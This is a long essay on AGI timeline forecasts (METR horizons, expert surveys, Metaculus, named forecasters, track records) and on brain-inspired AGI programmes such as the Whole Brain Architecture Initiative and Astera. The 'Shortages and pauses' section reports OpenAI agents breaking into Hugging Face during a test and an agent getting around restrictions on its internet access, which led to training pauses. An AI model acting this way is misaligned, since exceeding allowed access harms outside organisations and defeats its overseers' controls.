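His other objection matters more for AGI. The AI Futures Project treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to TED-AI as more AI research, so anything that brings the first closer also brings the second closer. People who expect AGI late usually deny this, arguing that AI will need data from other fields, which it can collect only as fast as those fields work. A superhuman AI researcher could design a better learning algorithm in a day, but it would have to wait three years to find out whether a new teaching method helps children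 over that period. METR studied only AI research, so its report doesn't bear on this dispute.

The authors had already made some allowance for such delays. In August, they changed the model so that improved methods take effect only after a company has trained a new AI system with them, which makes very fast progress less likely. Halstead also required at least six months between the automated coder and TED-AI in a quarter of his simulations, in case the model left out some unavoidable wait. Lifland thought that data might hold progress back more than the model assumes, especially where AI systems can't generate good training data themselves. But he also expected AI to speed up chip design and production, which the model leaves out.

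The range of 35% to 65% for TED-AI before 2028 suggests that the authors disagree about this step. Other people who take METR's report seriously are more cautious. Davidson is less confident than the project that progress will keep accelerating, though he expects AI research to become much faster if AI takes it over, even without a runaway loop. Thezvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below 50%, but would be surprised if nothing close to one existed by the end of 2028.

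### Shortages and pauses

A shortage of chips or electricity would delay these dates but might not stop progress. Suppose the 50% horizon doubles every 4 months, and half of this progress comes from growth in computing power. If that growth halved at the start of 2027, each doubling would take 5.3 months, and the year-long horizon would arrive in January 2029 instead of July 2028. If computing power instead stopped growing, doublings would take 8 months and the horizon would arrive in early 2030. The delay would be longer if many better algorithms work only in larger training runs. A war over Taiwan, where a single company makes most of the world's advanced AI chips, could stop the growth in computing power suddenly. Delays in building power lines and data centres would slow it more gradually.

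AI companies can also slow down on purpose, as OpenAI and Anthropic briefly did in 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in some reinforcement learning in August, after the company's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face during a test. OpenAI also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic paused some of its riskier training for several weeks that summer. In September, an agent at OpenAI got around restrictions on its internet access, and the Press Trust of India reported that the company would pause all other training and use of its most capable models with tools. OpenAI then withdrew GPT-6.1 Astra before its release because of alignment failures, according to thezvi's *AI #188*.

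These pauses have had little visible effect on the dates. Two weeks is an eighth of the 4-month doubling time. OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November. Anthropic also kept training new models, even though its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for the industry to slow down. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and SpaceXAI supported his call, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang and President Trump opposed it.

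A lasting agreement would matter far more. If companies halved the pace of progress from the start of 2027, the year-long horizon would move from mid-2028 to early 2030, as it would if computing power stopped growing. The companies would need a way to check that everyone had slowed down. According to thezvi in *AI #196*, OpenAI has published figures on how the perplexity of its pretrained models has improved, and proposed that other companies do the same so that they can measure the pace. Perplexity after pretraining would not measure progress from reinforcement learning, longer thinking and better software around the model, so a company could keep to the agreed pace on this measure while its agents improved much faster.

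The AI Futures Project's dates don't account for any such agreement. Since August, the project has forecast what would happen if companies developed AI as fast as technically possible, because it considers that more informative than guessing at policy. In November it also called for an industry-wide pause, which would make its dates wrong if it happened.

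## Surveys, markets and individual forecasts

The AI Futures Project's dates come from a few colleagues who share one model. Surveys and forecasting platforms collect answers from hundreds or thousands of people, most of whom have no model. Their median dates for something like AGI range from 2027 to beyond 2050.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Since 2016, AI Impacts, a small research group, has surveyed people who publish at the leading AI conferences. Its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) describes an October 2023 survey of 2,778 researchers. The questions from 2016 and 2022 were repeated almost word for word, so differences in wording can't explain much of the change in answers between those years.

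In 2023, AI Impacts asked some respondents when unaided machines would do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, assuming that nothing seriously disrupted science. Their combined forecast gave this a 10% chance by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047. A year earlier, the 50% date was 2060. AI Impacts asked other respondents when every occupation would be fully automatable, and their 50% date was 2116.

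The questions about tasks and occupations should have nearly the same answer, since occupations consist of tasks, but the dates are 69 years apart. AI Impacts assigned the questions at random, so one group is unlikely to have known more than the other. The people asked about occupations had first considered particular jobs, such as surgeon, and named one they expected to be among the last to be automated. Thinking about a job that is hard to automate probably led them to give later dates.

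AI Impacts surveyed more than 1,000 researchers in December 2024 but published the results only in September 2026. The median researcher expected AI to solve a famous open mathematics problem, such as one of the Clay Institute's Millennium problems, in about 2054 (Todd 2026, *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*). OpenAI claimed a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem in September 2026, and Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis followed in November. If either holds up, the median forecast was about 28 years too late. The survey reflects researchers' opinions in 2024, when the best model METR had measured had a time horizon of 40 minutes.

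Researchers' dates have not always moved earlier. Müller and Bostrom's *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (2025) reports a survey from 2012 and 2013 whose respondents gave even odds of high-level machine intelligence around 2040 to 2050. This meant a machine that could do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. AI Impacts' 2016 survey used a harder standard, and its 50% date was about 2061. From 2013 to 2023, the researchers' 50% date stayed between 24 and 45 years away, although the transformer and ChatGPT both appeared in that decade.

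### A standing panel of experts

The Forecasting Research Institute surveys a panel of AI scientists, industry leaders, economists and policy researchers every month. It also puts the same questions to members of the public and to superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments. In the eighth wave, between 20 April and 11 May 2026, it asked how likely most of the panel were to agree before 2100 that AGI exists, and in which year they would agree if they did. To qualify as AGI, a system must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every desk job.

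The median expert gave an 80% chance. If it happened, the median year was 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The often-quoted date of 2050 leaves out the 20% chance that the panel never agrees this century. Including it lowers the chance of AGI by 2050 to 40% and moves the date for even odds to about 2057. These figures are rough because the median answers to the two questions may come from different people. Spreading the 25% evenly between the survey and 2039 gives about a 6% chance before 2030.

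Other answers from the same wave suggest why the date is so late. The best 80% time horizon on METR's tasks was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median expert expected 3.4 hours by the end of 2026, a doubling about every seven months, but did not expect eight hours until 2030. Going from 3.4 hours to eight takes 1.2 doublings, so each would take nearly three years. Superforecasters expected eight hours in 2028, and the public in 2037. Three days before the survey closed, METR published a figure of 3 hours 6 minutes for Claude Mythos Preview, close to the 3.4 hours the median expert had forecast for the end of the year. If the experts' AGI date also assumes that progress will slow this much, its reliability depends on their reasons for expecting the slowdown.

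In mid-2025 and again in wave 8, the institute asked the panel to rate how important AI would be by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Among people who answered both times, the average rose slightly, from 7.86 to 8.06 for experts and from 7.50 to 7.89 for superforecasters.

Medians hide a good deal of disagreement. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half the variation in experts' forecasts came from differences between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. They also noted that the great majority of forecasts fell far short of what AI company leaders were warning of.

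Asking what a panel will agree on can also lead to misreported results. In 2025, the Forecasting Research Institute described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress and asked panelists what share of the panel would choose each as the best match for 2030. It first presented these shares as the probabilities of the scenarios. Suppose every panelist is certain that progress will be slow but expects a fifth of the others to call it rapid. They would all answer 20% for "rapid" while giving it no chance. The blogger titotal explained the error in detail, and the institute corrected both its report and *Introducing LEAP*. The AGI question from wave 8 has a milder version of this problem, since AGI could exist for a year or two before most of the panel agreed that it did.

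In wave 10, the Forecasting Research Institute asked what would follow from different speeds of AI progress. Its *Experts Forecast Rapid AI Progress Could Bring Health and Wealth Without Happiness* reports that experts expected tuberculosis, HIV/AIDS and malaria to kill 500,000 people in 2050 if AI progress by 2030 was rapid, and 1.65 million if it was slow. Experts who expect AGI late evidently still think the next few years matter.

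### Metaculus

Anyone can forecast on Metaculus and revise their forecast at any time. About 1,800 people have answered its question on "weakly general" AI, and about 1,900 have answered its question on "general" AI.

| Date of the forecast | Weakly general AI | General AI |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | – | June 2033 |
| 20 June 2026 | June 2028 | February 2033 |
| 26 October 2026 | September 2027 | November 2030 |

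The forecast date for general AI moved earlier by four months between October 2025 and June 2026, and by another 27 months over the next four months. These values are the latest available and predate METR's report from inside Anthropic.

The middle half of Metaculus's October forecast for general AI runs from March 2028 to October 2036. Interpolating between the lower end of that range and the median gives a little over a 40% chance that general AI arrives before 2030, about seven times the figure for the institute's experts.

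The middle half of the forecast for weakly general AI begins on 23 September 2026, a month before the forecast was made, so a quarter of the probability was on dates that had already passed. Some forecasters may think that an existing system would meet the criteria if anyone tested it, and others may not have updated their answers. The criteria are awkward to test because Metaculus' *When will the first artificial general intelligence system be devised* requires "a single unified software system" to pass every test. Companies have little reason to run their flagship models on a 1980s video game, a reading puzzle and a school exam to resolve a forecasting question.

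Some play-money prediction markets use similar criteria. One that copies the question about general AI has shown an expected year of 2036 (*When will the first general AI system be devised*). An expected year is an average, so a few bets on 2080 would make it later but hardly change a median.

### From 2050 to 2028

Part of the gap between the institute's experts and the earlier Metaculus date comes from how the questions were worded and when they were asked, rather than from disagreement about the speed of AI. The Metaculus figures can be used to estimate roughly how much each contributes.

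| Step | Median moves from | To | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| From the institute's experts in May to Metaculus on general AI in June | 2050 | February 2033 | about 17 years |
| Metaculus four months later | February 2033 | November 2030 | 2 years 3 months |
| Metaculus on weakly general AI instead | November 2030 | September 2027 | 3 years 2 months |

The four months between June and October account for a tenth of the gap, and the difference between Metaculus's two definitions accounts for about a seventh. The remaining 17 years reflect both different forecasters and another difference in definition. Metaculus's general AI has to be able to assemble a model car, but it does not have to outperform good professionals in every office job.

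The 69-year gap in AI Impacts' survey shows that wording alone could make this much difference. But the respondents also differ, since people who choose to forecast AGI on Metaculus probably follow AI more closely than the average economist and may be more excited by it. Forecasting skill seems to matter less, because the institute's superforecasters gave a date only three years earlier than its experts did. The institute could separate the effect of wording from the effect of who answers by asking its own panel Metaculus's question.

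### People who expect AGI soon

Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal's magazine in October 2026 that AGI was two to three years away. According to Tom's Guide, he had said five to ten years in December 2025 and around 2030 in May 2026. In ten months, his earliest date moved from late 2030 to late 2028, and his latest from 2035 to 2029. His standard for AGI is among the highest in use. He runs an AI company owned by Google and has acknowledged choosing some of his urgent language to make governments and economists take AI seriously.

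In November 2026, Shane Legg of Google DeepMind put the chance of minimal AGI before 2028 at 65%. He has given 2028 as his median estimate since around 2010, when hardly anyone in the field expected AGI so early.

Paul Christiano helped invent the training on people's judgements that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, and now heads the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit that works on keeping advanced AI under control. In an interview, *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he gave about a one-in-three chance of superintelligence within a year if developers do not slow down. By superintelligence he means AI so much better than people at almost everything that people could hardly compete with it or control it. If the chance stayed at a third each year, it would reach about 70% by the end of 2029. Christiano recently joined the board of OpenAI's foundation, but he was speaking for himself, and he wants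 the companies to slow down. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano, 2026), he says he expects rapid gains because AI is starting to automate AI research, as it already has mathematics.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, formerly of OpenAI, expects AGI around 2027 or 2028, according to Mint's report on a letter to his fund's investors dated 28 November 2026. The letter also praises Anthropic's prospects and is pessimistic about Nvidia's. He earns his living by persuading people to invest based on such views. The fund had suffered heavy losses in July. *Anthropic's AI Went on a Hacking RAMPAGE* (Shapira, 2026) discusses its collapse and links to a Bloomberg report that its assets had fallen to $10 billion. The losses don't show that his AGI date is wrong, because an investor can be right about a technology and still borrow too much or buy at the wrong price. In 2024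 he called AGI by 2027 plausible, so his date has become at most a year later in two years.

Patel's forecast has moved further. In 2025 he gave even odds that AI would learn on the job as easily as a person by 2032, and he now expects superintelligence by 2030. The Long Game's *Dwarkesh Patel on the World After AI's Next Leap* quotes his prediction of AI "at least as good as the best human experts in every field". One reader objected that he used AI at work every day and saw nothing of the kind. In *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026), Patel agrees that today's models are less productive because they can't learn as people do. His forecast depends on AI automating AI research despite this limitation, and on that research then giving AI the ability to learn as people do.

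It would be a mistake to count these forecasts as separate pieces of evidence. The AI Futures Project moved its dates mainly because of METR's report. Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, writes that Christiano's interview added to his reasons for shortening his own timeline. Thezvi complains that many people who revised their dates in November were belatedly reacting to what the companies had said for months. If *n* equally good forecasts have errors with a correlation of *r*, their average is worth only

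*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

independent forecasts. Ten forecasts with a correlation of 0.8 are worth about 1.2.

### People who expect a longer wait

Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, has a median forecast of 2040 for full automation. He discussed it with Kokotajlo in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), an episode published on 27 November. They disagree mainly about whether AI could make enormous progress by improving its own methods on a fixed stock of chips and data. Erdil gives this a 10% to 20% chance over the next three years, and Kokotajlo more than 50%. Kokotajlo expects weaknesses such as poor data efficiency to disappear quickly once AI has taken over AI research. Erdil thinks the evidence doesn't justify much confidence that this self-improvement would continue for long.

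Kokotajlo's odds are at least four to nine times Erdil's. They still agreed that the difference was not huge, because even a 10% chance would be reason enough to prepare. Although Erdil is one of the better-known sceptics of fast timelines, he expects that by the end of 2027 AI will be able to beat any game on Steam, the online games store, and robots will fold laundry at roughly human speed.

Erdil used to expect a much longer wait. The *Summary of Epoch's AI timelines podcast* gives his estimate as 30 to 35 years or more until AI drives substantial economic growth. In a 2025 interview, he and Tamay Besiroglu told Patel that AGI was three decades away, while they were launching Mechanize, a company that aims to automate all work. Its investors would presumably have preferred an earlier date. Erdil, Hassabis and Legg now work for the same employer and give dates from 2027 to 2040, so commercial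 interest can't be the main factor in a forecast.

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, argued against Kokotajlo in Bankless' *LIMITLESS* (2025). He regards AI as a normal technology, comparable to electricity, and expects it to take decades to transform the economy. Organisations have to change how they work before they gain much from a new tool, and they are slow to trust one where mistakes could do serious harm. His view allows for very capable models before 2030. It implies that they would meet a test-based definition of AGI long before they did most of the world's work.

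In 2022, Marcus predicted that AI would still be unable to do five things in 2029, and accepted that he would be wrong if it could do three of them. The five were following a film, answering questions reliably about a novel, working as a competent cook in an unfamiliar kitchen, writing more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description, and turning ordinary mathematical proofs into a form that a computer can check. AI systems now write formal proofs on a scale no human could, but cooking in an unfamiliar kitchen looks as hard for them as ever.

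### How earlier forecasts turned out

Benjamin Todd, who co-founded the careers charity 80,000 Hours, argued in March 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030. In October 2026 he compared 18 months of forecasts, including his own, with what had happened. In the table, "most forecasters" means the groups whose forecasts Todd compared with his.

| Quantity | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
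| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | 32% (Todd) | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, end of 2026 | 23% (Todd) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon, end of 2026 | 3 hours (most forecasters) | reached in April 2026 |
| Work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | 4% (most forecasters) | 5.7% |
| Annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic together, end of 2026 | $90 billion (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |

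LiveCodeBench Pro consists of hard problems from programming contests. Todd's forecasts for the first two tests were higher than most people's. Superforecasters and the public did worst overall, and AI experts did somewhat better.

Todd gives two reasons for his own errors. In early 2025 nobody could tell whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new. He also misjudged the shape of the curve. Suppose a model starts at 2% on a test and its odds of solving a problem double every three months. After three months it scores about 4%, and someone who adds two points every three months will expect 10% after a year. The model will score 25% by then, and 84% after two years.

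His selection isn't random, and many of the tests depend on the same skills in mathematics and programming, so one success can count several times. He may also have missed in the other direction at least once, with a median forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies' revenue at the end of 2026.

Other evidence is consistent with his main finding. In a tournament that closed in October 2022, superforecasters gave a 2.3% chance that AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and experts gave 8.6%. AI did so in July 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research* says recent test results suggest that the median expert on its panel is substantially underestimating progress. Cognitive Revolution's *It's Crunch Time* (2026) reports that Ajeya Cotra made predictions in January 2026 and by 5 March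 had published "I underestimated AI capabilities (again)".

*AI 2027* was closer than most forecasts. In August, its authors judged that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace it predicted, which means that developments it expected to take a year took between 13 and 17 months. It underestimated revenue, predicting that the largest AI company would bring in $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic's annual rate was around $65 billion. It overestimated progress on programming tests, predicting a score of 85% on SWE-bench Verified by mid-2025, when the best models reached about 75%. At least 16% of the problems were later found to have faulty tests, so 85% was about the highest score a model could get without having seen the answers.

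### When company leaders were wrong

Leaders of AI companies have usually been too optimistic. In April 2024, Elon Musk said that AI would probably be smarter than the smartest human by the end of 2025. In March 2025, Anthropic's Dario Amodei expected AI to write 90% of code within three to six months and essentially all of it within twelve. Fourteen months later, Anthropic reported that AI wrote just over 80% of its merged code, and most other software companies were well behind.

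But these errors were fairly small. Todd's rule of thumb is that what a company leader expects in six months will take six to 18 months. Applied to Hassabis's forecast of two to three years, the rule gives a date between late 2028 and late 2035. The rule comes from predictions over months, though, and may not hold over years. Company leaders also make many loose statements, so a generous judge can find one that came true.

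Forecasters with a commercial interest in AI were no less accurate than people with nothing to sell, though that interest is a reason to check their forecasts. They had seen unreleased models, which may have outweighed the temptation to exaggerate. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who foresaw the recent progress in mathematics. Todd recalls that Marcus called his July 2025 forecast "pure fantasy".

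Nathan Benaich's annual State of AI Report, widely read in the industry, usually makes about ten predictions for the next 12 months and publicly grades the previous year's. Benaich invests in AI companies, but readers can use these results to assess how far that affects his judgement.

### From test scores to AGI

If experts expected test scores to rise too slowly, their AGI date could be too late as well, by an amount that depends on whether we apply the error in years or as a ratio. In August 2025, Todd expected models to score 97% on FrontierMath in 2030. They reached 94% in September 2026, so he was off by nearly four years. Subtracting four years from the institute's AGI date of 2050 gives 2046. But progress that Todd expected to take about five years took little more than one. If AGI also took a quarter of the time the experts expect, it would arrive in 2032.

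Both corrections may be wrong, because AGI requires several abilities and won't arrive until AI has all of them. In 2024, an expert might have expected AI to master research mathematics in 2045 and lasting learning on the job in 2050. The mathematics came about 20 years early. This changes the expert's AGI date only if it is also evidence about learning on the job. It is some evidence, since the same companies are working on both with the same growing budgets. But the evidence is limited, because software can check a proof more easily than it can assess six months of work in a job.

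People who forecast AGI directly have often been too early. In 1965, Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, expected machines to be able to do any human work within 20 years. In 2023, The Decoder reported that Metaculus forecasters expected weakly general AI in January 2026. In 2020, they had expected it about 25 years later than that. Their median was at one point 18 October 2025, according to *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?*, a play-money market. The market itself has shown a 29% chance of weak AGI by the end of that year. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a single system. The Metaculus question was still open in October 2026. After ChatGPT appeared, the crowd overreacted and predicted AGI too early, while other forecasters in the same years underestimated how quickly AI would improve on tests.

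Most forecasters also expected AI to have little effect on employment and GDP by now, and Todd finds that they were right. Sceptics can reasonably take this as evidence that high scores don't soon lead to economic change. In 2016, Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years. Programs did become very good at reading scans, but hospitals kept hiring radiologists, who also talk to doctors, choose examinations and take responsibility for the result.

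The small economic effects seen so far are only weak evidence against AGI before 2030, because people who expected AGI by then mostly expected small effects at this stage too. Todd, for example, wrote in 2025 that most of the economy would continue much as normal for a while. Suppose small effects by 2026 had a 90% chance if AGI was coming before 2030 and a 97% chance if it was not. Seeing them would then lower someone's probability of AGI before 2030 from 40% to 38%. The few Metaculus users who have forecast the aftermath expect the large effects to follow AGI. They expect that five years after it arrives, 40% of Americans of working age and above will have jobs, compared with about 60% now, and the world economy will be growing by 7.4% a year.

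Forecasters also disagree about what a given test result would imply, as METR and the Forecasting Research Institute found when they questioned eight AI forecasting specialists and ten superforecasters for METR's *Forecasting impacts of AI acceleration* (2025). Revenue is a useful check because it rises only if customers find the models worth paying for. In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic together earned revenue at a rate of $100 billion a year, or about 0.1% of world output, too little to see in GDP. If that tripled every year, it would reach $2.7 trillion by July 2029, or about 2% of world output. Slowing revenue growth would therefore be an earlier warning for people with short timelines than a flat GDP figure, and revenue growth may already be slowing. In his November interview with Christiano, Patel asked why it was slowing if METR was right that AI progress had doubled in speed.

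## How brain-inspired programmes have changed since large language models

In April 2017, Hiroshi Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that the people involved in his organisation, the Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, had on average estimated that human-level AGI would arrive in 2030 (*Understanding Artificial General Intelligence*, 2017). Google researchers published the transformer two months later. The estimate was bold at the time, since AI Impacts' 2016 survey had given even odds by about 2061, but it is now close to the Metaculus median for general AI.

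Yamakawa thought that deep learning could already partly explain the function of about half of the neocortex's 14 billion neurons, and he expected researchers to cover the rest of the brain by building more modules and joining them. His reasons for forecasting AGI around 2030 had little to do with language. If AGI does arrive around then, it will more likely come from networks that nobody divided into brain regions.

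### The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative, a non-profit, was founded in August 2015 (Arakawa and Yamakawa, 2016). Its mission is to develop brain-based AGI in the open, as a public good. From the start, it had reasons besides speed for copying the brain. In 2017, Yamakawa told the Future of Life Institute that people would find it comparatively easy to communicate with an AI designed to think like a human, even if superintelligence arrived in the near future. In his 2021 paper, he added that a working model of the brain would help researchers study mental illness.

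At first the initiative had a goal but no method. According to a 2021 University of Tokyo press release, it met three obstacles in its first years. Very few people know both neuroscience and software, no one person can hold all the relevant neuroscience in their head, and somebody has to decide in how much detail to describe the brain. Yamakawa's solution was to divide the work between people who know neuroscience, who write a specification called the brain reference architecture, and programmers, who build from it without needing to understand the brain.

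The specification starts with anatomy. Its smallest unit is a population of mostly similar neurons in one region. Yamakawa chose this level because he judged that describing whole organs, such as the hippocampus, was too coarse to reproduce behaviour, and that including the chemistry inside cells would be unmanageable. He assumes that each population sends out one kind of information, like a variable in a program. The designers record these populations and the bundles of nerve fibres between them as a graph, along with the type of signal and, where known, the number of cells and fibres. The number of fibres is useful because it limits how much information one part can send to another.

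Next, the designers assign a function to each part of the graph by choosing a region, deciding what it does as a whole, and dividing that function among its populations. In the basal ganglia, for example, Yamakawa assigns the calculation of action values to one population in the striatum and the calculation of the prediction error *δ* to the dopamine cells of the substantia nigra.

The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative's *Brain-morphic Software Design Guide* (2023) separates what a circuit can do from what a designer wants it for, because it would otherwise be easy to assign almost any function to almost any circuit. For example, if two groups of neurons inhibit each other, the one with the stronger input can silence the other, wherever in the brain they are. A designer can use such a pair to choose between two actions, but first has to check that the signals reaching it could plausibly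 represent actions.

Several diagrams usually survive these checks, and the guide advises designers to focus more on listing every plausible candidate than on narrowing the list to one. The group compared the whole task to a "great crossword" in the title of a 2022 talk, which suggests why. Neighbouring regions have to interpret the signals between them in the same way, so each solved region restricts the answers for the next. Suppose 20 regions have ten candidate diagrams each, giving 10²⁰ combinations. If every connection between regions ruled out half of the remaining combinations, 67 connections would leave about one. But if each list has a 90% chance of including the correct diagram, there is only a 12% chance that all 20 do, and thus that the correct combination is among the candidates.

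Programmers then build every component with simple hand-written rules, so that the system runs from the start, and replace these one at a time with parts that learn. Different teams will build software for different tasks, and the shared anatomy shows which of their components correspond to the same part of the brain. The teams can keep the version more faithful to the brain or design a new one that combines the two. They can check the result by comparing its structure and activity with the brain's, or by disabling a component to see whether the software fails as a patient with the corresponding brain injury would.

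### A robot that loses its place

The initiative's collaborators have taken the hippocampus further than any other region, from anatomy to a working robot. In rodents, cells in the hippocampus fire when the animal is at a particular spot. Cells in the neighbouring medial entorhinal cortex fire at many spots and seem to help the animal keep track of its position from its own movements. In 2022, Akira Taniguchi, Ayako Fukawa and Yamakawa assigned the region the overall functions of working out where one is and grouping locations into places. In their model, the hippocampus combines an estimate of position based on movement with what the animal sees.

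Researchers had to adapt the brain's anatomy because the kind of probabilistic model they used cannot contain loops, whereas brain regions send signals back and forth. *From Whole-Brain Architecture to General-Purpose Intelligent Robots* (Taniguchi, 2025) describes the procedure. The designer sorts the connections into those that predict sensory input and those that infer the situation from it. A connection that would close a loop can instead become an input to the next time step.

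A robot can work out its position by repeating one calculation:

new belief in a place ∝ P(camera view | place) × belief expected after the last movement

This works well until someone picks up the robot and puts it down in another room, which engineers call the kidnapped robot problem. Suppose the robot assigns a 99.9% probability to being in the kitchen and 0.1% to being in the bedroom, where it now stands. If each view is 20 times as likely in the bedroom as in the kitchen, the bedroom's probability rises to 2% after one view, 29% after two and 89% after three. But many robots save computation by tracking a limited number of possible positions. If none of these is in the bedroom, the bedroom's probability is zero and stays zero no matter how many views the robot gets.

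In 2024, Takeshi Nakashima and colleagues combined a conventional map with a learned "world model", a network that predicts how a robot's observations will change. Taniguchi reports that the combination located the robot better than conventional models and solved the kidnapping problem.

This is a real engineering result, but it is hard to say how much the brain contributed to it. Engineers already had a cruder remedy, which was to add some random positions to those the robot is tracking. The world model also came from machine learning. The anatomy suggested which parts to combine and what information to pass between them, but other engineers might have tried the same combination without it.

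The group's account of the cortex uses the same multiplication. In *Data for Brain Reference Architecture of NY24CanonicalCorticalMicrocircuitsInference* (January 2025), Yamauchi, Tawatsuji and colleagues took the wiring of the cortex's six layers from seven publications. They propose that layer 4 turns input from the thalamus into evidence about the world and that layer 3 predicts what should come next. In their account, one group of cells in layer 5 carries that expectation, inhibitory cells help to multiply the evidence by it, and a second group in layer 5 represents the result. Experimenters could test this by recording from the layers.

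Much of the cortex is built on this pattern, so a correct account of it would matter more than an account of any single region. However, Yamauchi and colleagues acknowledge that there is too little literature on connections to inhibitory cells, and that their diagram uses only some of the known connections, chosen to suit the calculation. Someone modelling a different calculation could choose others. The diagram also covers only inference, and a companion paper covers decision-making, but the cortex does much more than these two things.

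### Progress along the roadmap

Yamakawa set out four milestones in 2021:

1. Anatomical data for almost the whole brain.
2. A diagram of functional components for almost the whole brain.
3. Integrated software that covers almost the whole brain.
4. A search for AGI among variants of that software, mainly in a virtual environment, with the constraints updated as neuroscience advances.

He gave no dates for them. *Technology roadmap toward the completion of whole-brain architecture with BRA-driven development* (Yamakawa, Tawatsuji and colleagues, 2023) then set out a plan for the technology needed to complete a whole-brain architecture.

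Anatomy has advanced furthest. The Whole Brain Architecture Initiative stated in the April 2024 revision of its guide that a collection named WholeBIF held anatomical data for the entire brain. But *A Roadmap for the Datafication of Comprehensive Anatomical Knowledge of the Brain* (Ashihara, Horiguchi and Yamakawa, 2024) said that covering the entire brain would require automatic methods. Both statements can be true if WholeBIF has an entry for every region but lacks much of the detail, in which case the first milestone would be partly complete.

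The second is much further off. The published component diagrams cover separate pieces, such as the hippocampus, the amygdala and the layers of the cortex. In February 2025, Taniguchi and colleagues joined the data for the hippocampus and the amygdala, a region involved in fear, on paper. They aim to build a robot whose emotions influence its route. In November 2025, Taniguchi listed testing the whole-brain architecture on real robots and coping with the scale of the task among the remaining problems.

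Limited funding may partly explain the pace. Yamakawa's main grant for this work is ¥74.36 million (roughly half a million dollars) from June 2022 to March 2027, according to *Analysis of Behavior Change Using Brain Reference Architecture*, an entry in KAKEN, Japan's database of public research grants. A single senior researcher at a leading AI company can earn more than that in a year. In the report for 2023, Yamakawa's team rated its progress as better than planned, but the plan covers data and a few brain regions and does not include AGI as a goal.

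### Language models as assistants and parts

The initiative's most practical response to large language models has been to use them in its own research. KAKEN's *2022 Fiscal Year Annual Research Report* explains that building the anatomical data by hand takes too much labour, so the team first looked into reading connections from the figures in papers. It then turned to language models, and by the 2023 report it had added data from about 250 papers to its database. It also began using the models to check component diagrams and automate their design.

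The team took particular care to judge whether the extracted information is credible, because a language model that invents a nerve connection could lead designers to reject a correct diagram. If the checks work, automation could improve the outlook for the later milestones, since software could propose in an afternoon what a person might take months to draw and test. The initiative's best chance of finishing by 2030 therefore depends on progress in models built without its method.

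Language models are also becoming part of the architecture itself. Taniguchi proposes to modernise the modules with transformers, and describes a household robot that combines a language model's plans with its own learned map of where things are. To bring a cup to the kitchen, the robot uses the language model to break down the request and the map to guess where cups are kept. He also asks whether language models correspond only to the brain's language areas, and whether researchers can make them more like the human brain. These questions are new since 2015, when the initiative expected to assemble intelligence from many smaller modules.

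The initiative's members have also given more attention to emotion and safety. A publication list on the University of Tokyo's *Brain-Inspired Intelligence* page includes a 2023 roadmap for emotionally rich conversation with language models, based on how the amygdala produces fear and motivation. In *Invitation to Submit*, Yamakawa and Taniguchi called for papers on the theme "Toward Safe Brain-Inspired AI" for a conference in November 2025. Yamakawa has also proposed that brain-like AGI could be a bridge between people and a superintelligence, which would give the programme a purpose even if others reached AGI first. This proposal extends what he said in 2017 about AI that people can talk to, so the initiative's emphasis has changed more than its aims.

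### Astera's billion dollars

The Astera Institute in California, where Steven Byrnes works on safety, has drawn almost the opposite conclusion from the success of transformers. Its founder, Jed McCaleb, made his fortune in cryptocurrency. Forbes' *This Crypto Billionaire Wants To Use The Human Brain As A Blueprint* (2026) reported in March that he had committed $1 billion to building AGI on principles taken from the brain, in addition to $600 million for neuroscience. The $1 billion is about 2,000 times Yamakawa's grant, and is also what Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta together planned to spend on capital every 12 hours in 2026.

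Dileep George, who leads the programme, has spent two decades on this idea. He started Numenta with Jeff Hawkins and later co-founded Vicarious. In 2017, he and his colleagues at Vicarious published a vision system modelled on the visual cortex that could read the distorted letters of CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out bots. The system needed about 300 times less training data than a comparable deep network. This was a success for a brain-inspired design, but it did not develop into a general system. Alphabet bought Vicarious in 2022, and George went to DeepMind.

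Neuroscientists at Astera plan to fit mice with small brain implants and record their neural activity during tasks such as navigating a maze. They want to build a library that links patterns of activity to particular perceptions and actions, then do the same with monkeys and people. George's group would turn the findings into new AI designs, which would inform further experiments. He hoped to have 30 researchers by the end of 2026. The institute intends to publish its work openly.

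Yamakawa argued in 2021 that researchers can use recordings of this sort to work out a circuit's function only where its activity clearly tracks something outside the brain, as it does in the cells that mark an animal's location. In most of the brain, each signal mixes many kinds of information. He preferred wiring because anatomists can map it almost everywhere. But wiring alone leaves many possible functions open, so his method produces many candidates. Astera can afford to collect both kinds of data and would benefit from doing so.

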